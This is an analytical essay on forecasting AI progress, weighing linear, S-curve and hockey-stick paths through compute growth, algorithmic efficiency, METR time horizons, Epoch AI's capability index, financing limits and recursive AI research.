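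But two years of steady gains don't establish the logarithmic rule. The index rose only about half as fast before April 2024, even though training compute was already growing about fivefold a year, and models without reasoning training have since gained only six points a year. So the slope depends on the method as well as the amount of compute. Outsiders also know little about the compute behind closed models released since early 2025, so they can't check whether the inputs have grown as steadily as the scores.

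### Bigger models, same algorithms

Researchers can isolate the effect of compute by comparing models that differ in size but share training methods. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, did this with Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They used METR's time horizon, whose logarithm behaves much like the index. If the rule is right, the logarithm of the horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute, with the same slope in both families.

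A straight line roughly fitted the data over about four orders of magnitude. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the families. Meta trained its large and small Llama models on the same amount of text, so some used their compute less efficiently than others. Correcting for this raised the figure to 95%. The evidence is still thin, because Whitfill and colleagues inferred the Qwen horizons from other benchmarks and measured the Llama horizons less carefully than METR normally would. A curve with slowly shrinking returns also fitted the points a little better than the straight line.

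The slope was about 0.45, so ten times the compute multiplies the horizon by about 2.8. With effective compute growing 1.18 orders of magnitude a year, the horizon should double in just under seven months, which matches METR's original estimate for 2019 to 2025.

The formula for the linear path doesn't match the recent pace. For the horizon to double every four months at the same slope, effective compute would have to grow about a hundredfold a year. Algorithms may have lately improved much faster than threefold a year, or reasoning models may get more out of each unit of training compute than Llama and Qwen did. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* mentions another possible reason, that o1 and o3 also use more compute while they answer. The formula leaves out that compute.

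### Measuring the gain from algorithms

Researchers estimate gains in algorithmic efficiency indirectly. They measure how fast capability grew, subtract the part they attribute to compute, and credit the rest to algorithms. An error in measuring capability growth or in estimating compute's share therefore carries over into the figure for algorithms.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate a gain of about 3.5 times a year this way, close to an earlier estimate of threefold. Their 95% interval runs from about two times to 37 times. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, an article on the paper behind the index, gives a figure of about six. The estimate also depends on the period chosen. If the horizon doubles every four months and compute grows fivefold, Whitfill and colleagues' formula gives a gain of nearly twentyfold, though some of that probably comes from extra compute used to answer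 questions.

If algorithms contributed a sixfold gain, the fall in compute growth from fivefold to twofold would slow progress by 27% rather than by a third. That difference is small given how far apart the estimates are. It matters more whether algorithms would keep improving at the same rate once compute growth slowed.

The worked example assumed that they would. Whitfill and colleagues assume the opposite, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and experiments need compute too. They borrow an equation from the economics of research:

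dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) E^λ.

The left side is the rate at which algorithmic efficiency improves, and E is the compute available for experiments. The exponent λ describes how much running more experiments helps. A positive β means percentage gains get harder as efficiency rises. While E keeps multiplying, researchers run more experiments each year and can offset the growing difficulty. If E stops growing, they run the same number of experiments on harder problems, and the yearly percentage gain shrinks. Over time, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E.

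In this model, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon. Whitfill and colleagues also tried a version in which progress depends partly on the number of researchers. In that version, halving compute growth would still cut horizon growth by about 45% if hiring continued at its old pace.

The table applies both assumptions to the index, starting from 14 points a year. In the last row, developers have a fixed budget, so compute grows only because each dollar buys about 1.4 times as much every year.

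| Yearly growth in compute | Points a year if algorithms keep tripling in efficiency | Points a year if algorithms slow with compute |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 14 | 14 |
| 2 times | 9 | 6 |
| 1.4 times | 7 | 3 |

Whitfill and colleagues then projected the time horizon using OpenAI's 2025 forecasts of its computing bill, in which growth continues at roughly the old rate until about 2028 and then slows. In this projection, a one-month horizon at 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability the delay is seven years, because the 80% horizon is shorter and more of its growth has to happen after the slowdown. If returns to compute are also shrinking, as the slightly curved fit suggested, the delays are longer, and the delay for a one-week horizon grows from two years to seven.

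These dates already look too late. If the horizon doubled every seven months from GPT-5's 214 minutes, it would reach one working week in the second half of 2027, but GPT-6 Astra had reportedly reached that by the autumn of 2026. This counts against the starting trend more than against the link between compute and progress, which can't be properly tested until compute growth slows.

### Can the inputs keep multiplying?

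Money is the input that people doubt most. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put this year's capital spending by the largest cloud companies at nearly $700 billion, and reported that even this was not buying enough compute to meet demand. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) expects industry-wide spending to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion during 2026, or almost 1% of world output. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, five of the biggest spenders were on course in June to be investing more than their operations brought in by the third quarter. They would then have to borrow, raise money from shareholders or run down their savings.

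So far they have found willing lenders. Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind it. In the largest deal, investors committed $34.5 billion to buy chips that Anthropic will lease for five years. Broadcom, which profits from the chip sales, agreed to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of this if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders charged 5.75% on most of the protected debt and 8.5% on the unprotected part, which also ranks behind it for repayment. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to limit AI compute in the near term. This seems right, but $50 billion is about a twentieth of one year's spending at the 2026 rate, and suppliers can guarantee the debts of only so many customers.

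The leading laboratories have also grown by taking a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI had 0.2 gigawatts of data-centre power at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Because chips also improved, its computing power roughly quadrupled each year, while the world's total AI computing power only tripled in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of that total. If they started at 20% and kept quadrupling each year while the world tripled, they would use about 80% of all AI computing power within five years. After that, they could grow only as fast as the chip industry.

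To keep compute growing fourfold a year from there, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year. Spending would rise from $1 trillion in 2027 to at least $8 trillion in 2030, around 8% of today's world output. Epoch AI thinks this could happen only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts Anthropic's own compute bill at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year, after growth of about fourfold a year. Three more years at that pace would take that one company's bill to about $2.6 trillion a year.

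The computing capacity of newly sold chips worldwide grew fastest in 2023, roughly sixfold, and has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Epoch AI found signs of a further slowdown, but they were not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

The physical limits look less pressing than the financial ones until about 2030. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* examined electric power, chip manufacturing, data and the unavoidable delays inside a very large training run. It concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations will probably be feasible by 2030. The largest run that Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶. At fourfold growth a year, training runs would reach the 2030 figure in late 2029, so these limits would not stop the trend before the end of the decade. Such growth would still be unusual,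 since even mobile phones, at their fastest, only doubled in number each year.

Power is the physical limit that gets the most attention. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reported another Epoch AI projection, that the leading supercomputer of June 2030 would need 9 gigawatts, nearly five times what all of OpenAI's data centres had at the end of 2025. But developers can spread their work over several sites, and Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Plans for sites up to January 2028 imply that it will double about every eight months from May 2026.

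Larger sites generally take longer to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimated that a very large data centre takes one to three years to build and that Meta's Hyperion site would be ready in late 2029 or 2030. Epoch AI's newer list shows Hyperion taking the record in January 2028. That planned date could slip, but the estimated wait for this site has become shorter.

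Memory chips may be a tighter constraint. High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor, made up 52% of the cost of AI chip components at the start of 2024 and 63% by May 2026. The increase may partly reflect newer chips that carry more memory, so it doesn't prove a shortage. But the price of renting AI chips rose by about 30% in early 2026. Customers using models also compete for the same chips as researchers training them.

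Text is the input that money can't easily multiply. *Slowdown After 2028* forecasts that developers will run out of natural text for training around 2027 to 2029. They can replace some of it with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, but this helps most in subjects such as mathematics and programming. The essay also suggests that reasoning training mostly draws out abilities the model already acquired from text.

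### By 2030 or much later?

Many forecasters argue from these limits that AGI will arrive either by about 2030 or much later. Developers are now multiplying their inputs at a rate they cannot sustain for much more than a few years. During those years effective compute will grow by many orders of magnitude, which might be enough to reach AGI. If it isn't, each further order of magnitude will take far longer, so the chance of reaching AGI in any given year will drop.

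*Slowdown After 2028* gives one of the stronger versions of this argument, forecasting that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027 to 2029. Repeating the roughly six years of scaling since ChatGPT would then take 20 to 25 years, and AGI could be decades away.

Ord also expects a slowdown, though he is less specific about its length. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord* he predicts "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026", because he thought larger models would still bring some gains and a lot of new compute was about to arrive. METR's horizons might also keep rising because developers spend more on each answer, which would hardly show in a benchmark that ignores cost. Since Ord expected the steady gains of 2026, they aren't evidence against his prediction.

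The argument is right that current input growth can't last. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projects that growth in compute, investment and energy will continue until 2030, but this doesn't contradict the argument because the report doesn't cover later years. It lists investor sentiment, regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and the automation of research as the most likely reasons for the pace to change before then.

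The "much later" part is weaker. The 20 to 25 years in *Slowdown After 2028* refer to training compute alone. Compute would multiply by about 1.5 to 1.7 a year instead of by five if its growth were three to four times slower on a logarithmic scale. If algorithmic efficiency kept tripling each year, effective compute would repeat the gains of those six years in about ten. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* similarly replies to Ord that annual gains of threefold from algorithms and 1.4-fold from hardware would still add an order of magnitude every 1.6 years, even if investment stopped growing as a share of the economy.

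That reply fails if algorithmic progress needs ever more compute for experiments. Suppose the threshold for AGI is equally likely to lie anywhere in the next several orders of magnitude of effective compute. Once spending levels off, the yearly chance of crossing it falls by about half if algorithms keep improving at the same pace, but by about four-fifths if their progress slows along with compute, and only the larger fall justifies the phrase "much later".

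How much a slowdown delays AGI also depends on how far away AGI is. If the frontier gains 14 points a year on the index from GPT-6 Astra's 167 until the end of 2029, it reaches an invented AGI threshold of 210 in the autumn of 2029, before the slowdown begins. It would reach a second invented threshold, 250, in 2032 if there were no slowdown. With flat spending from 2030, it would reach 250 in late 2034 if algorithms keep improving at the old rate, and around 2042 if they don't.

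A real slowdown would probably also be more gradual than in this example. Epoch AI notes that even if yearly spending stayed flat, the total stock of chips would keep growing for years and chips would keep improving. Developers could also shift money from chips to research, which METR's researchers expect to offset part of the slowdown in time horizons. The safer conclusion is that AGI is more likely in any one year before 2030 than in any one year soon after, provided that neither a new method nor AI's own research speeds up progress. How much more likely depends on whether algorithms can keep improving without much more compute, which can't be determined from Llama and Qwen.

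### A line with no finishing point

If the frontier gained 14 points a year from GPT-6 Astra onward, it would reach 180 in the summer of 2027 and 200 in early 2029. Nobody knows which score on the index would count as AGI, so neither date is a forecast of when it will arrive. Epoch AI warns that an absolute score means nothing by itself.

*A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* explains why giving people the same tests and marking their score on the scale doesn't work well as a remedy. Most people get nearly everything right on abstract visual puzzles but do little better than guessing on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the reverse. A single number can't place people above these models on the puzzles and below them on the science. The analysis therefore uses four separate scales, and a model could pass people on one years before passing them on another.

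Testing models on actual work is more direct, but so far it has given only a rough lower limit. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a November 2026 test in which the organization gave six models tasks from its own work. None met its standard for employees, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest-scoring models on the index. If any score corresponds to a competent Epoch AI employee, it is probably higher than theirs, but the test can't show whether the difference is five points or fifty.

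## The S-curve path: a method levels off and another takes over

The linear path assumes that a method keeps improving for as long as developers can multiply its inputs. People who expect the S-curve path doubt this because they think every method has a ceiling. But a method far below its ceiling looks just like one with no ceiling.

### Why an early S-curve looks exponential

The logistic curve, the standard S-curve, has the formula

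h(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀))).

Here h is whatever is growing, such as the time horizon, and t is the date. K is the ceiling, r is the initial growth rate, and t₀ is the inflection point, the date when growth switches from speeding up to slowing down. At t₀ the exponent is zero and e⁰ is 1, so h is K/2, half the ceiling. Other S-curves have other ratios. In the Gompertz curve, the ceiling is about 2.7 times the value at the inflection point.

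Long before t₀, the term e^(−r(t − t₀)) is so large that dropping the 1 added to it barely changes the result, which leaves K e^(r(t − t₀)), an ordinary exponential. A curve with twice the ceiling and an inflection point one doubling time later reduces to the same exponential, so early results can't distinguish the two curves.

In this invented example, the horizon starts at one minute and at first doubles every four months.

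| Month | No ceiling | Ceiling of 10,000 minutes | Ceiling of 1,000 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 24 | 64 | 64 | 60 |
| 32 | 256 | 250 | 204 |
| 40 | 1,024 | 929 | 506 |
| 48 | 4,096 | 2,906 | 804 |

After two years the three horizons are within 7% of each other. In its note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) reports that its choice of tasks alone often makes a horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. The logistic curve falls to half the exponential only at its inflection point. When it has reached a tenth of its ceiling, it is only 10% below the exponential. Many measurements together can reveal a smaller gap than a single measurement can, but not a gap of a few per cent.

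Even the inflection point is easy to misread. The yearly gain in minutes is largest there, so progress can look faster than ever, although doublings are coming at half their original pace.

### A staircase that looks like a ramp

Suppose there are only three methods, and each adds 30 points to a capability index. Their inflection points come in years 2, 5 and 8, and each method makes about nine-tenths of its gain over four years.

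| Year | Capability | Gain over the year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 34.1 | |
| 5 | 45.0 | 10.9 |
| 6 | 55.9 | 10.9 |
| 7 | 64.0 | 8.1 |
| 8 | 74.7 | 10.7 |
| 9 | 84.5 | 9.8 |
| 10 | 88.6 | 4.1 |
| 11 | 89.7 | 1.1 |

Capability rises by eight to 11 points a year through year 9, even though each method's own contribution goes from almost nothing to more than nine points a year and back again. Then the gains collapse. A forecaster looking only at total capability could not foresee this, because the gain in year 9 is normal. The forecaster would also have to know that the third method was already past its inflection point and that nobody had a fourth.

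Two years of steady gains on the Epoch Capabilities Index are therefore compatible with the S-curve path, provided new methods or improvements keep arriving as older ones level off. Researchers have to examine what makes up the overall gain to find out whether the current method is close to its limit.

### An inflection point in June 2025

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, tried to date the inflection point of the current curve. They used METR's results for 15 models, each among the best of its time, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. They fitted a logistic curve directly to the time horizons in minutes and got an inflection point of 6 June 2025, eight months before they released the paper. METR had fitted a similar curve to earlier data and put the inflection point far in the future.

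The logistic curve also fit the data much more closely than METR's exponential. Its mean squared error was 27, or a typical error of about 5 minutes, compared with 340, or about 18 minutes, for the exponential.

Their second model gives a reason for the slowdown. It separates a model's base ability, which comes mainly from its size and training text, from what it gains by reasoning:

h = γ₁ × b × (1 + γ₂ × r).

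Here b and r are logistic functions of the model's release date that run from zero to one, and γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. For a model without reasoning training, the bracket is 1. Ge and colleagues multiply the two abilities because they argue that reasoning can't exist without a strong base model and greatly increases what that model can do. If γ₂ were 9, fully developed reasoning would make the horizon ten times as long.

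The base curve fitted to METR's results has its inflection point on 21 November 2024, ten weeks after OpenAI released o1-preview. The reasoning curve has its inflection point on 6 June 2026. On this account, base ability was already levelling off when reasoning models arrived, and gains from reasoning kept overall capability rising. Overall capability would then level off too unless somebody made another breakthrough of similar size. When Ge and colleagues replaced the two logistic curves with exponentials, the mean squared error rose from 204 to 2,875.

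Ge and colleagues are cautious about how much this establishes. All the comparisons use the same AI models the curves were fitted to, so none of them tests a prediction. The two-part model has more parameters than METR's exponential, and the comparison is uneven because each fit minimised a different kind of error. The assumption that base and reasoning ability multiply still needs testing, and each combines many separate improvements. They consider continued exponential growth plausible and say they want to show how fragile the existing forecasts are. The abstract of *Position*, the version for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, repeats this aim and calls for better ways to evaluate AI forecasts. Its full title makes the stronger claim that AI capabilities "are not increasing exponentially".

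### A ceiling of about 200 minutes

The simple curve can be checked against later models because its ceiling is twice its value at the inflection point. METR estimated, using its 2025 tasks, a horizon of 94 minutes for o3, released that April, and 109 minutes for Grok 4, released in July. The inflection point falls between the two releases, so the curve's value there is roughly 100 minutes and its ceiling is roughly 200.

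| Model | METR's tasks | Horizon in minutes | Compared with a 200-minute ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Old | 289 | 1.4 times |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | New | 320 | 1.6 times |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | New, private tasks only | 431 | 2.2 times |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | New | 719 | 3.6 times |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | New | At least 960 | At least 4.8 times |

The first row is the fairest comparison because it uses the old tasks. METR added Opus 4.5 to its chart on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the paper's date, but the paper's 15 models stop at GPT-5.1 Codex Max. Opus 4.5 alone is weak evidence, however. Its 95% interval runs from 110 to 1,268 minutes, so its true horizon could easily have been below 200 minutes.

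The later models exceeded the ceiling by much more, but on different tasks. The January 2026 change of tasks raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, the largest increase among the models METR remeasured. The same increase would raise the ceiling to about 310 minutes. Opus 4.6's horizon would still be more than twice that, and it would stay above the ceiling even if publicly available tasks were excluded. Only a second correction, for errors in the human completion times, might bring it below the ceiling. Mythos Preview would have to lose two-thirds of its measured horizon to fall that far.

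This seems enough to reject the date of June 2025. METR published its figure for Opus 4.6 on 20 February, 11 days after the date on the paper. The essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* lists the paper first among S-curves that forecasters drew too early. The list also includes repeated official forecasts that solar power's growth would slow and that falling birth rates would level off. It is a good warning against assuming that a trend will bend just as somebody analyses it. But it contains only forecasts that predicted a bend too early, so it can't show how often such forecasts fail.

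Ge and colleagues expect levelling off only if breakthroughs stop, so a defender of their forecast could say that one must have happened. But Opus 4.6 came out less than three months after GPT-5.1 Codex Max, and Anthropic didn't present it as a new kind of model. If ordinary updates can count as breakthroughs after the fact, no result could contradict the forecast.

### Minutes or doublings

The early inflection point is probably due largely to fitting the horizon itself instead of its logarithm. A curve that puts GPT-4's horizon at 11 minutes, instead of the 5.4 METR measured on its old tasks, is off by a factor of two but by less than six minutes. A curve that puts GPT-5's horizon at 150 minutes instead of 138 is off by only 9%, but by 12 minutes. Measured by squared error in minutes, the second miss is more than four times as bad.

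As a result, the five models released before 2024, all with horizons of nine minutes or less, had almost no effect on the fitted curve. Its shape depended mostly on the releases since late 2024. Over that period the horizon in minutes rose in a roughly straight line, as a logistic curve does near its middle.

METR fits the logarithm of the time horizon, so a miss by a factor of two counts the same for GPT-4 as for GPT-5. This suits the data better because the uncertainty grows in proportion to the estimate. METR's interval for GPT-5 on the old tasks ran from 68 to 281 minutes. A curve that typically passes within five minutes of estimates this uncertain is mostly fitting noise.

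On a logarithmic axis, a levelling S-curve would appear as a rising line that bends towards the horizontal. METR's series shows no such bend up to early 2026. The longest horizon grew about 17-fold in the 23 months from GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then 12-fold in the next 12 months, to Opus 4.6. The logarithmic scale is an imperfect measure of difficulty, since Nguyen and Fithian found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI models than tasks of two or three minutes. But this would exaggerate progress in the earlier period, when models were moving through that range, so later progress should have looked slower, when in fact it looked faster.

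A higher ceiling is still possible. Moss's *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* compared several trend shapes and found that a curve with a ceiling fitted the record about as well as the others. His curve levelled off in ability, which is closer to the logarithm of the horizon, so it could fit the strong recent models that Ge and colleagues' simple curve cannot.

### Why the two-part model is harder to test

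The two-part model stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026, then flattens. Before that date, a time horizon on METR's old trend would have supported both models equally.

The two forecasts began to differ at about that date, but there is little later evidence to compare them with. METR's existing tasks could no longer measure the best models reliably, and horizons measured on the longer tasks that Kinniment and colleagues introduced in November are not strictly comparable with the series that Ge and colleagues used.

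As a rough check, suppose the horizon had doubled every 196 days, METR's long-run figure, starting from GPT-5's 138 minutes in August 2025. It would have reached a little over seven hours by early July 2026, when the reasoning curve was about halfway up. If the base curve had nearly finished rising by then, the whole model's ceiling can't be much more than twice that horizon, or about 15 hours. Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours in May. GPT-6 Astra would be far beyond the ceiling if it can finish tasks that take people a working week, as press reports claim. These comparisons mix old and new tasks, so they count against the model but don't disprove it.

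The estimated date of the reasoning inflection was poorly supported from the start. It lies more than six months after the last of the 15 models, of which at most seven were reasoning models. The fit therefore covered only the lower part of the reasoning curve, and small changes in early results can greatly change the estimated ceiling.

Ge and colleagues also support the model with a theorem, but it covers a simpler case, the product of several logistic curves with evenly spaced inflection points. The product grows exponentially before the first inflection point, keeps growing until the last, and then levels off. Their proof of this is correct, but growth slows steadily between the first and last inflection points. Suppose three technologies each double the horizon once a year. Together they double it every four months. Doubling takes six months after the first levels off and 12 after the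 second does. In METR's record, by contrast, the doubling time got shorter after 2024.

The fitted model avoids this because its bracket includes a 1. The factor by which reasoning multiplies the horizon is one before reasoning exists and rises later, so the arrival of reasoning can speed up growth. This form is much closer to how one method succeeds another, but the theorem doesn't cover it.

### What older technologies did

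Richard Foster, a consultant at McKinsey, popularised the idea that technologies follow successive S-curves among managers in *Innovation* (1986). He plotted a technology's performance against the effort put into it. Early work brings little improvement, then progress comes quickly, and near the technology's physical limit even large budgets bring only small gains. A new technology starts on a separate curve, often while the old technology still performs better. Established companies then tend to keep spending on the old technology for too long.

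Foster's horizontal axis measures effort rather than time, which matters when people apply the idea to AI. A developer that increases its effort fivefold every year reaches any given ceiling much sooner than one with a constant budget. A method can also stop improving well below its ceiling if the developer moves its money elsewhere, and on a chart of progress over time this looks the same as reaching the ceiling.

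Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis (2005), in *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation*, checked the S-curve against the histories of 14 technologies in four markets. Performance stayed flat most of the time and improved in jumps of irregular size and timing, rather than along the single smooth curve that the theory predicts. The curves of rival technologies sometimes crossed several times, or never, instead of crossing once as the new one overtook the old.

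If AI methods behave like these technologies, a flat year is weak evidence that a method has reached its limit, since long flat stretches came before further jumps. The logistic formula would then forecast poorly even for a single method. AI methods may improve more smoothly, because developers try many small improvements at once and release models every few months. Still, 14 technologies are a better guide than one well-chosen example, and they suggest that most handovers are less steady than the one in the numerical example above.

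The airspeed record shows how a series of S-curves can end. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes three or four generations of aircraft engines, from propellers to ramjets, each of which improved until it reached its limits. The record then stopped at about 3,500 km/h because nobody had enough economic reason to develop a faster engine, and regulation didn't help. So a technology can level off from lack of demand as well as lack of new ideas. AI developers currently have plenty of buyers and investors, but their spending can't keep multiplying at its present rate for long.

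### From pre-training to reasoning

The closest AI equivalent of one method taking over from another came around the end of 2024. Until then, most progress in language models had come from pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text from a very large collection. Developers made each generation larger and trained it on more text.

In November 2024, Reuters' *OpenAI and others seek new path to smarter AI as current methods hit limitations* quoted Ilya Sutskever as saying that the results of scaling up pre-training had levelled off. Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and left to start Safe Superintelligence, had been one of the strongest advocates of scaling. At a conference the following month, he predicted that pre-training in its existing form would end, because computing power keeps growing but there is only one internet to train on.

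OpenAI had released o1-preview by then, and Epoch AI has found faster progress among reasoning models. This fits the S-curve path, because a new method appeared just as people were losing confidence in the old one, and progress sped up.

The claim that pre-training levelled off is the weaker part of the S-curve story. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by about eight points a year before April 2024, when almost no models had reasoning training. Models without it have since gained about six points a year, a slowdown of about a quarter and well short of a plateau. The six-point rate may also understate what pre-training could have achieved, because leading developers moved much of their effort to reasoning. Foster would have called this a shift of investment to a newer curve, and it could have happened even if pre-training still had much room to improve.

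No one can cleanly separate the two methods' contributions either. Every reasoning model starts as a pre-trained one, so better pre-training raises the scores of reasoning models too. Ge and colleagues' base curve, with its inflection in November 2024, closely matches Sutskever's account, but this isn't independent confirmation, because their model assumes that progress consists of these two components and that each one levels off. Fitting the model to data only estimates when they do.

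Sutskever later extended his argument in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He called the years from 2012 to 2020 an age of research and those from 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and said the field was now returning to research, "just with big computers". He doubted that a hundred times more scale would transform what AI can do. In his view, current models generalise much worse than people, and fixing this needs new ideas.

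The models of 2026 are evidence against the short-term version of this claim. The index rose about as fast after the interview as before it, with methods that look from the outside like extensions of those already in use. But Sutskever had said that current approaches would keep improving for some time before they stalled. His prediction was about where they stop, so a year of continued progress doesn't refute it. He is hardly a neutral judge, though, because his company was founded in the hope of finding the replacement.

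### When the test reaches its ceiling first

Many supposed plateaus in AI come from the tests. In Epoch AI's formula, a benchmark score is a logistic function of the difference between a model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. If capability rises in a straight line, the score on any one benchmark follows an S-curve over time. It flattens near 100% however fast the models are improving.

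FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems, went through this cycle in 14 months. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best model solved about 5% of the problems when the tier launched in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. It then solved the last problem no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch AI corrected many faulty problems in June 2026 and reduced the tier from 50 to 43 problems.

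The top score on the index rose about 17 points between GPT-5, in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra. If that gain raised a FrontierMath score from 5% to 97.6%, another 17 points would add only about two percentage points, or one problem. On a chart of the scores, progress would appear to stop in the autumn of 2026 because the test had no unsolved problems left.

Scores on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles, rose almost as quickly. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2025, leading reasoning models scored only a few per cent, although ordinary people could solve the puzzles. In February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6%. The low scores of early 2025 were therefore not the limit of reasoning models.

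High scores don't show that models have mastered the underlying ability either. In March 2026, the foundation released ARC-AGI-3, which uses interactive games, and no frontier model reached 1% at release. A saturated test can't show how fast models are improving or how much they still have to learn. A claim that ability has plateaued needs evidence from several unsaturated tests on which scores have stopped rising while developers keep trying to improve them.

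### Where reasoning might level off

Such evidence is most likely to come from work that a computer can't mark. Reinforcement learning needs a signal of success. In mathematics and programming that signal is immediate and easy to get, but for choosing a research direction it may take years to arrive, and experts may disagree about it. Newsroom America, summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's November results still showed exponential gains in some abilities but weaker performance on tasks that need judgement. For example, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

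Models could be poor at judgement and still be improving quickly, so one round of weak results can't show a plateau. The slow growth that Naam reports on OpenAI's real internal tasks comes closer to showing a slowdown. But it covers only four months at one company, and he compares real work with a projection from test tasks, so it doesn't yet establish that reasoning is levelling off.

Other evidence suggests that current methods may not level off soon. METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 with access to data on training and unreleased models. According to Infobae, it saw no sign that algorithms, computing or data would pose a major obstacle over the next 12 months. METR said it wasn't confident in this conclusion because its view of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the visit.

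*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* suggests a fallback, which it acknowledges is crude, for people who don't trust any account of what drives the trend. It uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that a process whose workings are unknown will, on average, last about as long again as it already has. Counted from 2019, the current trend is seven years old, so the median forecast is that it will last another seven. The chance that it ends within two years is 1 − 7/9, or 22%.

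The answer also depends on what counts as the process. Reasoning models are only about two years old, so by the same rule they have even odds of levelling off within the next two. Both figures can be right, because the longer trend has already continued through one change of method. On the S-curve path, the chance of a slowdown by 2028 is the chance that reasoning levels off multiplied by the chance that nothing is ready to replace it. If reasoning has even odds of levelling off, the essay's 22% requires a slightly better than even chance that a successor arrives in time.

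## The hockey-stick path: AI speeds up AI research

On the S-curve path, progress continues only if researchers find a new method before the old one levels off. On the hockey-stick path, AI does more and more of that research. Each improvement in AI then makes the next one come sooner, so progress could speed up even if nobody hired more people or bought more chips.

### Where the bend is

An ordinary exponential curve looks like a hockey stick, but it has no real bend because its growth rate is constant. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and doubles every year. On a ten-year chart, which ends at 1,024, the line stays near the bottom until about year 6 and then rises steeply. On a 20-year chart, which ends just above a million, year 10 is only a thousandth of the way up, and the line seems to turn at about year 16. The apparent bend depends on where the chart ends, and it disappears on a logarithmic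 axis.

A hockey stick needs a rising growth rate, so that each doubling takes less time than the one before. Exponential growth alone is not enough; in an example from a post on the Princeton CITP blog, a savings account paying 1% interest grows exponentially, but its owner never experiences a "wealth explosion". A hockey stick bends upwards even on a logarithmic axis. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which behaves like a logarithmic scale, the yearly gain would have to keep rising from its present level of about 14 points. Some forecasters fit such curves to METR's time horizons, but a steady exponential fits the same results about as well.

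### Good's argument and its gap

In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work could design better machines than people can, because designing machines is intellectual work. He concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, published by the research organisation Forethought, gives a modern version of the argument, in which AI that could replace human research labour would probably compress decades of scientific and technological progress into years or months.

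Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. A better machine may be a better designer, but the next improvement may also be harder to find, and his argument doesn't establish which effect is larger. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* calls this the question of returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much extra intelligence a system gains by using what it has to improve itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes the same objection to Good. Even full automation of AI research needn't lead to an explosion if ideas become harder to find or something else holds the research back.

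### The research equation

Economists usually write the contest between effort and difficulty as

growth rate of A = R^λ × A^(−β),

leaving out a constant that sets the units. This is the equation that Whitfill and colleagues used for the effect of a compute slowdown, with research effort, R, in place of experimental compute. A is still algorithmic efficiency.

As before, λ describes how much extra effort helps, and β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. When λ is 0.7, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.6 times as fast, because some of them duplicate each other's work. When β is 1, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency halves the percentage rate at which the same researchers can improve it further.

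While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire. Now suppose AI can do all of it. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R grows in proportion to A. Putting A in place of R gives

growth rate of A = A^(λ−β).

Growth speeds up as A rises if λ is larger than β, and slows down if λ is smaller. Researchers usually express the condition for acceleration as r > 1, where r = λ/β is the return to research.

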